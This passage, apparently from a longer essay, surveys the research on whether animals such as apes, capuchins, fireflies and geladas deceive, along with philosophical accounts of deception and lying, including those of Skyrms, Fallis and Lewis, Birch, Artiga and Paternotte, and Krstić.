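### Do apes understand false beliefs?

In the standard test of whether children understand false beliefs, a person puts something away and leaves the room, and somebody else moves it. Children of about four can usually say that the person will look in the old place. Chimpanzees failed several nonverbal versions of the test. Call and Tomasello (2008) reviewed 30 years of research in *Does the chimpanzee have a theory of mind?* and found solid evidence that chimpanzees understand others' goals, perceptions and knowledge, but no evidence that they understand false beliefs.

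Karg, Schmelz and colleagues (2016) tested in *Differing views* whether chimpanzees could predict what a rival chimpanzee with a mistaken view would do. Two sticks of food were the same size, but one looked bigger from the rival's side. The rival chose first, out of sight, so a chimpanzee that understood the rival's view should then have chosen the stick that looked smaller to the rival. The chimpanzees chose that stick more often than they did in a version without a rival. But without a rival, they preferred the stick that looked bigger from the other side, so they may have expected the rival to share their own preference, without considering how the sticks looked to it.

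In 2016 Krupenye, Fumihiro Kano and colleagues reported the first positive result. They showed chimpanzees, bonobos and orangutans a film in which a person in an ape costume, hiding from a man, went into one of two haystacks. The costumed figure left altogether while the man was away. When the man came back to search, an eye tracker recorded where the apes looked. Of the 30 apes that looked at either haystack, 20 looked first at the one where the man would expect to find the figure. In a second film, about a stolen object and two boxes, 17 of 22 did the same. Chance alone would produce results at least this lopsided about one time in ten for the first film and one in sixty for the second. The apes could not have been looking at the real hiding place, because both possible places were empty by then.

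Heyes suggested that the movements and colours in the films might have drawn the apes' eyes. The researchers then showed apes a version with moving shapes in place of the actors, and the effect disappeared. In 2019 Kano, Krupenye and colleagues combined the film with the goggles idea. Apes first learned from their own experience that a barrier was either opaque or see-through, then watched a film in which somebody moved an object while a person was behind the barrier. Only the apes that had found it opaque looked towards where the object had been, as if they expected the person to look for it there by mistake.

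That experiment is the strongest evidence for false belief in apes, since all the apes saw the same film. But an overlapping team ran it, and an independent group would have to repeat it before we could rely on it. The method came from research on human infants, and several laboratories have failed to reproduce the infant results. Even human adults do not always look where the theory predicts. These failures show that first looks are an unreliable measure, though not that the ape results are wrong.

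The evidence from monkeys is mixed. In 2011 Marticorena, Santos and colleagues found that rhesus monkeys looked longer when a person who had seen where an object went searched in the wrong place. The monkeys seemed to have no expectation about where a person with a false belief would search. But a 2020 study of Japanese macaques found that their gaze anticipated a mistaken search.

| Animal | What others see or hear | What others know | What others falsely believe |
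|---|---|---|---|
| Chimpanzees | Good evidence for sight, less for hearing | Good evidence for what rivals have seen, none for what they have heard | Some evidence from first looks |
| Bonobos | Few direct tests | Some evidence, from three animals | Some evidence from first looks |
| Macaques | Good evidence in contests over food | Some evidence from looking times | Mixed evidence |
| Ravens | Good evidence for sight | Some evidence that they treat informed and uninformed rivals differently | No good evidence |

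The tests in the last column are weaker evidence of deception than they may seem, because in all of them the animal watched somebody else make a mistake. It did not cause the mistake or benefit from it. The two chimpanzees that pointed Woodruff and Premack's trainer to the empty container did cause a mistake, but only after hundreds of trials. No experiment has yet shown an animal misleading a rival in a new way because it expects the rival to believe something false. The evidence so far supports concealment based on what others see, and perhaps on what they know, but not intentional deception in the full sense.

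### Kanzi's imaginary juice

An animal planning such a deception would have to keep in mind a situation it knows isn't real. According to Courtland, Robert Mitchell argued in 1993 that animals should show some sign of pretending before anyone assumes they deceive intentionally. Wild chimpanzees sometimes carry sticks as if they were infants, but they may have other reasons for doing so.

*Chimps engage with pretend objects, suggesting they have imagination* (Why Evolution Is True, 2026) describes an experiment by Amalia Bastos and colleagues with Kanzi, a 43-year-old bonobo who had learned to communicate with symbols. Kanzi first watched somebody pour real juice into one of two cups, and he pointed to the correct cup in all 18 trials. Then the experimenter pretended to fill both cups from an empty jug, pretended to pour one of them back, and asked where the juice was. Kanzi chose the cup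 that still held pretend juice in 34 of 50 trials, although he got no reward for being right.

He did not seem to think the pretend juice was real. Given a choice between real and pretend juice, he chose the real juice in 14 of 18 trials. In a third experiment, with imaginary grapes in jars, he was right in 31 of 45 trials.

Both of the main results are well above chance, but he was still wrong about a third of the time. He might also have simply avoided the cup that had just been emptied. He would know from everyday experience that when somebody tips out one cup, the drink is in the other, and this rule gives the right answer whether or not he imagined any juice. One test would be to pretend to fill one cup, empty it and fill it again, leaving the other empty. An animal following the rule should then choose the wrong cup.

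Even if Kanzi did imagine the juice, he went along with a pretence someone else had started and did not try to fool anyone. He also spent his life among people and learned symbols for absent things, which may have helped him express an ability that all bonobos have, or may have given him one that other bonobos lack. He died in 2025, so researchers will have to test other apes to settle the question, preferably ones never trained with symbols.

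## Does deception require an intention to deceive?

Fallis and Lewis, in *Toward a Formal Analysis of Deceptive Signaling*, describe the traditional view in philosophy that deceiving people means making them believe something false on purpose. By that standard, no experiment has yet shown an animal deceiving.

The best argument for requiring an intention to deceive is that the requirement separates deceiving someone from misleading them by accident. Suppose a woman misreads a timetable and tells her guest that the last train leaves at eleven, when it leaves at ten. He misses it and has to stay the night. She has misled him, but few people would say she deceived him, even if she is glad of his company. If she had read the timetable correctly and said "eleven" to keep him there, she would have deceived him. Her words, his false belief and the missed train are the same in both cases, and only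 her intention is different.

Fallis and Lewis raise two difficulties for the traditional view. First, people can deceive without producing an outright belief. A big bet at poker may not convince an opponent that the player has a strong hand, but it may create enough doubt to make him fold. A defender of the view can accommodate this by saying that a deceiver intends to make someone's beliefs less accurate. Second, and more seriously, the view excludes the *Photuris* firefly and most other animals that biologists call deceptive.

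In *Deception*, Artiga and Paternotte (2017) describe a dilemma for the usual definitions of human deception: they need intention to distinguish deception from error, but requiring it means they do not apply to fireflies. The rival accounts are therefore attempts to rule out accidents without requiring intention.

### Skyrms's account: moving probabilities the wrong way

The philosopher Brian Skyrms proposed the most influential rival account in 2010, based on probabilities instead of beliefs. These probabilities depend on how often a signal occurs with each state of the world, so the receiver does not have to believe or calculate anything. Skyrms counts a signal as misinformation if it raises the probability of a state that is not the actual one or lowers the probability of the actual state. He calls it deception when a signaller systematically sends misinformation that benefits the signaller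 and harms the receiver.

The invented example about alarm calls shows how this works. If false alarms occur on 10 per cent of safe occasions, an alarm raises the chance of a predator from 1 per cent to about 9 per cent, and lowers the chance of safety from 99 to 91 per cent. Skyrms measures the information that a signal carries in favour of a state as

log₂ [P(state | signal) / P(state)].

For an alarm, this comes to about 3.2 bits in favour of a predator and −0.12 bits in favour of safety. The call moves the probabilities in the right direction when there is a predator, but when there is none it moves them in the wrong direction and is misinformation. A capuchin that regularly clears its neighbours off a banana platform with false alarms benefits at their expense, so it deceives them in Skyrms's sense.

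The example also shows why it may be better to describe animals in terms of probabilities than beliefs. After an alarm, the listener has about a 9 per cent chance of being in danger. That is a good reason to run, even though it would be odd to say the listener now believes there is a predator.

### Learning something true can look like misinformation

Fallis and Lewis agree with Skyrms that a deceptive signal is a misleading one that benefits its sender, but they think he defines "misleading" too broadly. Suppose a street performer hides a ball under one of three cups, and you turn over the third and find it empty. The chance that the ball is under the first cup rises from one third to one half. If the ball is under the second cup, the probability of a false state has gone up, so by Skyrms's definition you have received misinformation, even though you have only correctly ruled out the third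 cup.

They propose that a signal is misleading only if it makes the probabilities as a whole less accurate. Measures of accuracy sometimes disagree, but they always agree when there are only two possible states. In that case, a false alarm lowers the probability of the true state and raises the probability of the only false one, so it is misleading by any measure.

The firefly case gives a different result. Suppose that of every 100 places where a male *Photinus* might flash, five contain a receptive female of his species, one contains a predatory *Photuris* female, and 94 contain neither. Also suppose that both kinds of female always answer.

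| What is there | Before an answering glow | After an answering glow |
|---|---|---|
| *Photinus* female | 5% | 83% |
| *Photuris* hunter | 1% | 17% |
| Neither | 94% | 0% |

If a hunter is there, her glow raises the probability that a hunter is there from 1 to 17 per cent. It also makes a *Photinus* female much more probable, but only by ruling out an empty place, as turning over the third cup did. Fallis and Lewis concluded that the hunter's glow would have been deceptive when the mimicry was new, because a glow then pointed almost entirely to *Photinus*. It no longer misleads males once their responses have adjusted to the presence of hunters.

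Skyrms had used the same firefly as his standard example, remarking, "I would say that this qualifies as deception, wouldn't you?" In *Altruistic Deception*, Birch (2019) objects that a definition meant for biologists should not exclude one of their core examples. Fallis and Lewis (2021) try to include the firefly. Their paper, *Animal deception and the content of signals*, offers a new account of what signals mean, designed to explain how mimicry misleads a receiver.

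### When the sender's benefit explains nothing

Fallis and Lewis's second objection is to how Skyrms measures benefit. Skyrms compares the sender's score with what it would have scored if the receiver had known the truth. In one of Fallis and Lewis's invented games, a signaller scores 4 by misleading the receiver, would score 0 if the receiver knew the truth, and could have scored 12 by sending a signal that revealed nothing. The signaller benefits in Skyrms's sense, but that benefit doesn't explain why it sends the misleading signal, which may be a mistake. Fallis and Lewis therefore require a benefit that makes the signal no accident, for example because selection favours sending it.

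They drop the condition that the receiver must lose. People sometimes deceive others to help them, and a loss to the receiver does not explain why a misleading signal exists.

A game that Skyrms invented poses a problem for their own account. In Fallis and Lewis's version of the story, a male must choose where to mate with a female whose type he cannot see. The three types are equally common. The table gives the female's payoff first, then the male's.

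| Type of female | On dry land | In the water | On the beach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Terrestrial | 2, 10 | 0, 0 | 10, 8 |
| Amphibious | 0, 0 | 2, 10 | 10, 8 |
| Aquatic | 0, 0 | 10, 10 | 0, 0 |

Suppose terrestrial and amphibious females give the same call and aquatic females give another. A male that hears the shared call does best by going to the beach. If the female is amphibious, her payoff is 10 instead of the 2 she would have got if he had known her type, and his is 8 instead of 10. Skyrms counts this as deception. He used a modified version of the game, in which every signal is deceptive by his definition, to argue against Kant's claim that universal deception is impossible. Fallis replied in *Skyrms on the Possibility of Universal Deception* that the receivers are only less well informed than they could have been, not misled.

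Suppose the terrestrial and amphibious females have separate calls, but each type gives the other's call two times in nine. When an amphibious female gives the terrestrial call, the male's probability that she is amphibious falls from 33 to 22 per cent. Fallis and Lewis count this as deception because his probabilities become less accurate. But he still goes to the beach, as he did when the two types shared a call, and everyone's payoff is the same. If the loss of accuracy never affects what he does, selection cannot favour it, and it seems to be an accident. Fallis and Lewis point out that the arrangement is stable but admit that selection does not make this use of the call more common.

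### A fair bargain that contains deceptive signals

Martínez's *Deception as cooperation* uses the same game to question whether deception in this sense has to be exploitative. The best arrangement for the females sends every terrestrial and amphibious female to the beach, giving females an average of 10 and males 8.7. The best arrangement for the males gives males an average of 10 and females 4.7. A fair-minded designer might choose the point halfway between, where females average 7.3 and males 9.3.

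One way to reach that point is to have three signals, called "land", "water" and "beach" after the place the male goes when he receives each one. Terrestrial females signal "beach" 70 per cent of the time and "land" otherwise. Amphibious females signal "beach" 30 per cent of the time and "water" otherwise, and aquatic females always signal "water". When an amphibious female signals "beach", the signal lowers the probability that she is amphibious from 33 to 30 per cent and raises the probability that she is terrestrial to 70 per cent. She benefits and the male loses, so the signal is deceptive by Skyrms's definition. Martínez shows that it is also misleading by the accuracy measures that Fallis and Lewis recommend.

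Martínez accepts that a misleading signal that benefits its sender captures much of what we mean by deception. He objects to concluding from one signal that the sender is manipulating the receiver, when the arrangement as a whole may be fair to both. Animals are unlikely to evolve this bargain, because a female would do better by always signalling "beach", but the point also applies to alarm calls. In the worked example, when false alarms occur on 10 per cent of safe occasions, a monkey loses 0.50 units per occasion if it always flees and 1.00 if it never flees. Each false alarm harms the monkey, but it is still much better off with the alarm system than without it.

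Peter Godfrey-Smith proposed that a deceptive use of a signal is one that would undermine the signal if it became more common. False alarms fit this well, because listeners should stop fleeing if too many alarms are false. However, *Deception in Sender–Receiver Games*, an earlier paper by Martínez, presents games in which deceptive signals can become arbitrarily frequent without undermining the transfer of information.

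### Can an animal tell a white lie?

A teacher who assures a weak student that his essay is not the worst in the class may be deceiving him out of kindness. Birch wanted to know whether animals do anything similar. If deception must harm the receiver by definition, they can't, and biologists would have no reason to look. His own definition leaves out both benefit to the sender and harm to the receiver. A signal is deceptive if it meets four conditions:

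- It leads the receiver to do something in the situation where the sender gives it.
- The receiver responds in this way because the response benefits receivers in a different situation, which the signal makes more probable.
- The signal is part of a strategy, meaning a pattern of behaviour that can pass down the generations.
- Selection has maintained the strategy at least partly because of the effects of the receiver's response in the situation where the sender gives the signal.

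The second condition explains what is wrong in the firefly case without requiring the male's probabilities to become less accurate. Males approach a glow because approaching benefits them when a mate is there, and the hunter exploits this. Honest but vague signals do not meet the condition. For example, if monkeys use one call for leopards and snakes, and climbing a tree is a good response to both, listeners climb because it benefits them in either case.

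Birch's example of a possible white lie comes from pied babblers, one of the species that drongos rob. Adults give a "purr call" when they bring food to the nest, and by 14 days old the nestlings have learned to associate it with food. In experiments that Birch cites, nestlings learned this faster when researchers played extra purr calls at feeding times. After the young birds leave the nest, adults also purr when they have no food, including in the minutes after a predator alarm. The young move towards the adult and away from the danger.

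Birch argues that the young birds come because they have learned that the call means food, not because coming has saved them from predators before. If so, the adult deceives the young but also benefits them, which Birch calls cooperative deception. It would be altruistic only if calling reduced the adult's lifetime reproduction, for example by attracting the predator, and nobody has shown that it does.

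Whether the purr call is deceptive depends on why young birds respond to it. Adults also purr to lead them between feeding sites, so the call may come to mean something like "follow me", which would be true when a predator is near. Selection may also have favoured young birds that respond to purr calls partly because responding takes them away from predators. One test would be to compare hungry and well-fed young birds after an alarm. If they come because they expect food, the hungry ones should come more readily.

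Birch knows of no other convincing example and thinks there are probably few. The sender would have to know better than the receiver what was good for the receiver, which is most likely when adults deal with inexperienced young.

### Behaviour whose function is to mislead

Artiga and Paternotte also reject any requirement of benefit or harm. They define deception in terms of function, the effect that explains why something exists. A heart pumps blood and makes a thumping noise, but hearts exist because they pump blood, so pumping is their function. On this account, something is deceptive if it has the function of misinforming another individual, or of keeping that individual from acquiring information, and succeeds in doing so.

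The function comes from natural selection in the firefly, but in humans it can come from an intention. When Bill Clinton said, "I did not have sexual relations with that woman," his statement had the function of producing a false belief because he intended it to produce one. This use of "function" is broader than the usual biological one, and it makes intentional deception a kind of functional deception.

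Artiga and Paternotte exclude accidents from deception without mentioning benefit. If a capuchin mistakes a shadow for an ocelot and calls, it may misinform its neighbours, but it is not deceiving them, since such alarms exist because they have often enough carried true information about predators.

A capuchin that clears others off a feeding platform with a false alarm uses the same hiccup that warns of real threats, and hiccups presumably exist because they warn. To count the false alarm as deception, we have to show that a narrower behaviour, hiccuping beside food that other monkeys are guarding, persists because the others flee. Whether the call is deceptive may change during an animal's life. If a young capuchin first hiccups out of agitation and later learns that hiccuping gets it food, only the later calls are deceptive, although it may understand no more than it did the first time.

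Artiga and Paternotte accept that whether a behaviour counts as deception depends on its evolutionary history. If a sudden mutation made some animals misuse a signal, Artiga and Paternotte would at first regard the misuse as a kind of collective error. It would become deception only once selection had kept the behaviour because it misled others. This view is hard to apply because researchers can seldom observe the relevant history.

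### Deceivers that send no signal

The philosopher Vladimir Krstić argues that all the accounts based on signals also fail because some deceivers do not send a signal. Artiga and Paternotte give several examples. A cichlid fish of Lake Malawi pretends to be dead and attacks the small scavengers that come to feed on it. The common sea dragon, a relative of the seahorse, looks like seaweed.

The force of these examples depends on how "signal" is defined. Artiga and Paternotte's definition requires that the receiver's response also evolved. Predators have not evolved a special response to sea dragons that look like seaweed, so the sea dragon's shape is not a signal under this definition. But it is a signal if the term covers any behaviour or structure that evolved because of its effect on those who perceive it. The zoo chimpanzee that hid stones under hay is more difficult for signalling accounts,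 because he seems to have misled the visitors by removing evidence, and it would be a stretch to say that he sent them a signal.

Krstić thinks an account based on manipulation could also cover deceivers that send no signal, but nobody has a satisfactory definition of manipulation. He therefore considers the functional account the best current theory of deception.

### Deception as a kind of mimicry

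The functional account still needs a definition of misinforming, and Birch pointed out that neither of the obvious ones works. Defining it as causing a false belief may exclude insects from the account, while Skyrms's definition includes honest signals that are merely vague.

Artiga and Paternotte (2023), in *Deception as Mimicry*, argue that deception requires the receiver to end up with a false representation. A representation is an internal state that is about something and can be accurate or inaccurate, and it need not involve concepts or be as sophisticated as a human belief. On one simple theory, a state in a male firefly's brain represents a mate if the mechanism that produces it has the function of producing it when a mate is present. When a *Photuris* female's glow triggers that state, the state is false, so the male has been misled even if the glow made his probabilities more accurate.

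They then define deception as a special kind of mimicry. A trait is deceptive if its function is to cause a false representation by partly copying a model that would cause the same representation. The hunter's glow copies a *Photinus* female's glow, and Clinton's denial copied the statement an honest speaker would make.

Some mimicry is not deceptive by this definition. Monarch and viceroy butterflies look alike and both taste unpleasant, so a bird that has tried one avoids the other as well. The bird may not know which species it is looking at, but the resemblance does not have the function of giving it a false representation.

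Requiring a deceptive act to copy something does not add much, because Artiga and Paternotte allow the model to be one that has never existed, so that they can cover sentences nobody has said before. Most deceptive acts will copy something in that sense. The more important change is that hiding the truth is no longer enough. In 2017 they included keeping another animal from acquiring information, but in the later paper a deceiver has to produce a false representation or maintain one that the receiver already has.

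### Can people deceive without intending to?

In *Deception and Self-Deception* (2025), Krstić extends the functional account to people. He argues that human deception does not have to be intended, although it is never an accident or a mistake.

A hypothetical shopkeeper adds up bills carelessly. When he undercharges, the till is short at the end of the day and he takes more care, but when he overcharges, nothing prompts him to look for the mistake. Over the years, he settles into habits that overcharge people, and these persist because his customers believe his totals. He has never intended anyone to believe a false total. On the traditional view, he has made a long series of errors, while on the functional view, he deceives his customers much as the firefly deceives males, by doing what has brought benefits in the past.

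Krstić wants such an account mainly to explain self-deception. If deceiving requires intention, a man who deceives himself must plan to make himself believe something false, and he would know about the plan. Other philosophers avoid this paradox by saying that people deceive themselves unintentionally, but Krstić objects that this turns self-deception into an accident or a mistake. If a habit of thought can have the function of misleading the person who has it, self-deception can be unintentional without being accidental.

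Such habits may be hard to distinguish from ordinary carelessness. If the shopkeeper had always been bad at arithmetic and happened to profit from it, his errors would have no function, but an observer who saw only the bills could not tell the difference.

### Comparing the accounts on four cases

The table applies each account to the firefly, a gelada pair that mates silently, a capuchin that gives a false alarm near food, and the woman who misread the timetable.

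| Account | Firefly | Quiet geladas | Capuchin's false alarm | Honest mistake |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traditional | No | Only if they intend the leader to believe something false | Only if the caller intends others to believe something false | No |
| Skyrms | Yes | Yes, if silence makes a mating seem less likely and this regularly benefits them at his expense | Yes, if such calls regularly benefit the caller at others' expense | No, because it is not systematic |
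| Fallis and Lewis (accuracy) | Not once males have adjusted | Yes, if silence makes a mating seem less likely and the benefit explains the silence | Yes, if the benefit explains the call | No |
| Birch | Yes | Only if silence counts as a signal and affects what the leader does | Yes, if it is part of a strategy that selection has maintained | No |
| Functional | Yes | Yes, if their silence exists because it keeps him uninformed | Yes, if the habit exists because it misleads | No |
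| Mimicry | Yes | Only if their silence has the function of giving him a false representation or maintaining one | Yes, if the habit exists because it misleads | No |

On every account, the woman who made an honest mistake has not deceived her guest. This weakens the best argument for the traditional view, because deception can be distinguished from accidents without appealing to intention.

The rival accounts also agree that a capuchin can deceive without intending to, provided that the effect on its neighbours helps to explain why it calls. Birch defines deception in terms of strategies that can pass from one generation to the next, so a trick that each capuchin discovers for itself may not qualify. That seems too strict, because the neighbours lose their bananas whether or not the trick is passed on.

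The geladas are the most difficult case. Suppose, for illustration, that a follower is mating out of the leader's sight 2 per cent of the time, and that such pairs call in half of their matings. If the leader hears nothing, the chance that a follower is mating falls from 2 per cent to about 1 per cent. When a quiet pair is mating, that small shift is away from the truth, so their silence is misleading on both Skyrms's account and Fallis and Lewis's. If such pairs never called, silence would leave the chance at 2 per cent and would not be misleading. On the 2019 accuracy account, then, the geladas may have a better claim to be deceivers than the firefly, which is the opposite of what most biologists would say.

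Artiga and Paternotte's two definitions also give different results here. Under the first, the pair's silence is deceptive if its function is to keep the leader uninformed. Under the second, the result depends on how he represents his females. If he represents them as feeding quietly, the silence may maintain that representation after it has become false. If he isn't representing them at all, the pair is only hiding the truth. Philosophers who hold the traditional view often make a similar distinction between deceiving people and keeping them uninformed, though Roderick Chisholm and Thomas Feehan argued for a wider sense of deception that includes both.

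Even without the requirement of intention, the gelada case is not easy to settle. Researchers would no longer have to find out what the pair is thinking, but they would have to show that the silence persists because it keeps the leader uninformed, and nobody has shown that either.

### What intention explains that function does not

A defender of the traditional view can accept that fireflies mislead males, and not by accident, but still deny that this is the same as human deception. A behaviour's function explains why it exists, whereas an individual's intention explains what it is trying to do now and what it will probably do if circumstances change.

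Suppose the careless shopkeeper has a neighbour who overcharges deliberately. Their bills might look identical for years. If customers start checking the totals, the cheat will look for another way to overcharge them, while the careless man will just stop profiting from his mistakes. If someone points out an error, the careless man will probably correct it and may be embarrassed, whereas the cheat will pretend to be embarrassed. Calling both men deceivers because their bills have the same function omits the difference customers would most want to know about. The same difference separates a capuchin that has learned that hiccups bring bananas from one that wants other capuchins to think an ocelot is nearby.

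The two shopkeepers also deserve different kinds of blame, the cheat for dishonesty and the careless man for negligence at most. Nobody blames a firefly. The defender argues that if deception is a wrong that one person does to another, it must involve something the person could have decided not to do.

All of this is compatible with the functional account. Artiga and Paternotte can say that the cheat's deception gets its function from an intention and the careless man's from habit, and then blame the two people differently. An intention to deceive also doesn't settle how much blame someone deserves, since the teacher who spares a student's feelings intends to deceive him and may have done nothing wrong. A defender of the intention requirement can reply that supporters of the functional account then still have to appeal to intention to answer the questions that matter most to us.

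Much of the remaining disagreement is about what the word "deception" is for. Birch treats biological deception as a technical term that he thinks need not match ordinary usage. He compares it with altruism, a term biologists apply to a diseased ant that leaves its colony and dies alone, without supposing that the ant cares about the others. Artiga and Paternotte want a single concept that covers deception with or without intent, partly because it is often difficult to tell whether a monkey or an ape intends to deceive. This is a good practical reason for a broad term, but applying that term to a gelada or a capuchin leaves open what the animal intends.

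## Can an animal lie?

Many people would say that a firefly deceives her prey but would not call her a liar. In *Can Animals Lie?*, Sebeok (1986) noted that the answer depends on what animals intend and on what counts as a statement. Research on animal deception has concentrated on intention, but making a statement may be harder for an animal than intending to deceive.

### The usual definition

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Definition of Lying and Deception* (2008) gives the most widely accepted definition: to lie is to make a statement to another person, believing it to be false and intending that person to believe it.

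A statement needs signs whose meaning depends on convention, such as words, Morse code or a nod in answer to a question. Faking a limp or wearing a wedding ring when unmarried can mislead people, but neither is a statement.

The speaker must also address the statement to someone. Suppose two criminals know that the FBI is tapping their phone, and one tells the other a false time for a pick-up. On this definition they are trying to deceive the agents but are not lying to them. Some philosophers find this requirement too strict.

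To lie, a speaker has to believe the statement is false, but it may happen to be true. In Jean-Paul Sartre's story *The Wall*, a prisoner tells his interrogators that a comrade is hiding in the cemetery. He thinks he is sending them to the wrong place, but the comrade is there. The prisoner has lied without deceiving them about where the comrade is.

Finally, the speaker must intend the hearer to believe the statement. A statement can be a lie even if the hearer does not believe it.

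### Lies that fool nobody

Thomas Carson challenged this last condition with the example of a dean who punishes students for cheating only if they confess. A student who cheated tells the dean that he did not, knowing that the dean won't believe him. Carson also describes a witness who gives false evidence because he is afraid of the defendant, although the case against the defendant is so strong that nobody will believe the testimony. Philosophers call such statements **bald-faced lies**. If they are real lies, lying does not require an intention to deceive.

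Defenders of the usual definition have two main replies. Some say that the student is not asserting anything, and so is not lying. Jennifer Lackey argues that he is being deceptive, because concealing information is enough to count as deception. Krstić (2021) answers with a case in which Pinocchio lies to the police to help them. Because his nose grows when he lies, a false statement can show them the truth, and he does not mean to mislead them or conceal anything.

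Ordinary usage doesn't settle the dispute. The handbook chapter *Bald-Faced Lies* reports experiments in which people often judged bald-faced falsehoods to be both lies and deceptive.

Even if lying does not require an intention to deceive, animals may be unable to lie. Actors and people telling jokes say false things without meaning to deceive anyone, so philosophers who drop the intention need another way to separate lies from jokes and acting. Carson requires the speaker to guarantee, at least implicitly, that the statement is true, and Roy Sorensen requires an assertion. No experiment has shown an animal trying to give another a false belief, and if a capuchin cannot intend its neighbours to believe that an ocelot is near, it is hard to see how it could guarantee to them that one is.

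### Silence and misleading truths

A gelada that keeps quiet while mating makes no statement, so it is not lying, even if it intends to keep the leader ignorant. A person's silence can be a lie only when it stands for a statement. For example, Eric Meza, a prospective juror in California, stayed silent and did not raise his hand in response to questions. The court treated this as a negative answer and found him guilty of perjury.

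Silence can be evidence without being a statement, just as people can infer a lot from a window that was left dark with no message intended. The imagined monkeys nearly always called when they found food, so a companion's silence was good evidence that it had none.

People can also deceive by saying something true. In one of the encyclopedia's examples, John asks his girlfriend Mary whether she has seen her former boyfriend Valentino this week. She truthfully replies that Valentino has had mononucleosis for the past two weeks, but she went out with him the night before. Philosophers call this a palter, and it is not a lie under the usual definition.

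An animal might do something similar. Suppose a capuchin notices a snake too far away to be dangerous, and gives the alarm only when a dominant monkey is sitting on a platform full of bananas. The snake is real, but the call makes the danger seem greater than it is. Wheeler's study would not have counted this as deception, because it excluded any alarm given when the observers could see a predator.

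Some writers define lying much more broadly, to include any behaviour whose function is to give others false information or deprive them of true information. By that definition fireflies lie, and so do geladas if their silence has that function. But this is the same as functional deception, and it doesn't distinguish Mary's answer from a flat denial.

### Do alarm calls state anything?

Vervet monkeys give different alarm calls for leopards, eagles and snakes. In 1980 Robert Seyfarth, Dorothy Cheney and Peter Marler reported how vervets responded to recordings of these calls. The monkeys ran into trees when they heard a leopard alarm, looked up and took cover for an eagle alarm, and looked down for a snake alarm, often standing on their hind legs. Many biologists concluded that the calls work rather like names for predators, whatever the caller has in mind. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's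 *Animal Communication* (2024) describes objections to this view, including evidence that only the males' calls fall clearly into three types.

The philosopher Ruth Millikan argues that such calls both report a situation and direct a response to it. A vervet's leopard alarm means something like "leopard" and "climb" at once. She calls these signals "pushmi-pullyu representations", after the two-headed animal in the Doctor Dolittle stories.

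Human language can separate reports from instructions. Someone who hears "there's a leopard by the river" might climb a tree, fetch a camera or ask how the speaker knows. "Climb!" tells the hearer what to do without stating anything, so it cannot be a lie, though someone might use it to trick people. If an alarm call is partly a report, that part can be false. Withrington, in *Teleosemantics and Animal Communication*, gives the example of young vervets, which often give eagle alarms for harmless birds. These calls are errors rather than lies, and the vervets make fewer of them as they get older.

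For a false alarm to be a lie, the caller must believe that what it reports is untrue. Wheeler's capuchins come fairly close to this, since they showed no sign of having noticed danger and so probably did not think a predator was there. But a liar must also understand what the signal means. Suppose a tourist has learned that a certain foreign phrase clears a crowded bench, without knowing that it means "wet paint". If she uses it to get a seat on a bench she can see is dry, she has tricked people but has not lied to them about the paint. A capuchin that has learned that hiccups clear a platform may be in the same position.

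Someone who asserts something is also answerable for it, in that others are entitled to rely on it and to complain if it was false. Siberian jays respond less to warnings from neighbours than to warnings from former members of their group, but this may be no different from ignoring a clock that is often wrong. Callers correcting themselves would be better evidence that animals are answerable for their calls. Researchers could show a monkey a model leopard, wait for the monkey to give the alarm, and then let only that monkey see that the leopard was a fake. If the monkey then did something to cancel the alarm, it would be treating its call as a claim that ought to be true.

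Philosophers influenced by Paul Grice add that communication has to be open. Suppose a guest wants more wine but doesn't want to seem rude, so he leaves his empty glass where the host will notice it. By Grice's standard, the guest is not communicating, because he does not want the host to recognise his intention. Holding up the glass and catching the host's eye would count as communication. Richard Moore argues that eye contact can make an animal's intention open in this way, without the animal having complicated thoughts about other minds. If he is right, many ape gestures meet Grice's standard. But apes mostly gesture to get others to do things, so most of their gestures are requests rather than statements. The best evidence that apes sometimes call to inform others comes from chimpanzees' calls to companions that have not noticed a snake.

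In *Are Humans the Only Animals That Lie?*, Hurt reports the biologist Marc Bekoff's view that a dog bows before rough play to show that it wants to play and not fight. A dog that bowed and then attacked in earnest would appear to be lying, but it might only have learned that other dogs relax after a bow.

### What could make a signal false?

A lie must have content, meaning something it represents as true. *The Content of Animal Signals* (Stegmann, 2018) compares several theories of what gives an animal's signal its content. The table applies four of these theories to the hunting *Photuris* firefly.

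| Whose account | What gives a signal its content | The hunter's glow |
|---|---|---|
| Andrea Scarantino | The states that the signal makes more or less likely | It carries information about mates, hunters and much else, and it is unclear whether any of this can be false |
| Fred Dretske | Whatever the signal has the function of indicating | It does not falsely indicate a mate, because its function is to mislead males |
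| Ruth Millikan | The state that the signal evolved to correspond to, and that must hold for the receiver's response to work as it evolved to | It has no content, by Stegmann's reading, because hunter and male are not cooperating |
| Ulrich Stegmann | Whatever accompanied such signals when receivers acquired their response | "A female of your species is here", which is false |

Stegmann objects that Scarantino's account gives signals far too much content. An eagle alarm makes it more likely that the eagle will go hungry and that the caller has stopped feeding, but no biologist thinks the call means either of these things.

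Withrington defends a version of Millikan's account and approves of its not counting the hunter's glow as true. But a signal with no content is not true either, and a lie needs content that the liar believes to be false. Stegmann's account does better on this point.

Withrington has a different objection to defining a signal's content by what benefits the receiver. The definition can make a signal mean something the sender cannot recognise. A vervet gains little by climbing a tree if the leopard has just eaten, so the call might have to mean "hungry leopard", even if vervets cannot tell a hungry leopard from a full one. Withrington therefore requires that the content also be something that normally causes the sender to signal.

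That condition matters for lying, because a liar has to know what the statement means. On Stegmann's account, the content of the glow comes entirely from the history of the males that respond to it, so the hunter can send a false signal without knowing what it means. Withrington's condition involves the sender, but only through what causes it to signal, and does not require it to believe or disbelieve anything.

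Dorit Bar-On and Mitchell Green suggest that many animal signals express feelings about something, such as fear of a leopard. If so, a false alarm is not a lie, because it is more like a fake smile than a false statement. This account may fit capuchins, which also give their "hiccup" alarm call when other monkeys attack them. However, Stegmann notes that a call could express fear and still have content of its own.

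Palazzolo (2026), in *What is Animal Communication?*, thinks that Millikan's and Green's theories of communication apply to both animals and people, but finds such general theories less useful for explaining how language evolved, where the psychology of the communicators matters more. They are less useful for explaining lying for the same reason. A theory that gives content to both a firefly's glow and a witness's testimony does not explain why only the witness could commit perjury.

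### Koko and the sink

Apes that have learned signs from people avoid some of these problems, because people agree on what the signs mean. The best-known story of an ape lying is about Koko, a gorilla that the psychologist Francine Patterson taught to sign. According to Futility Closet (2008), Koko's attendants found a steel sink torn from its moorings. When they confronted her, she pointed to her pet kitten and signed "Cat did it."

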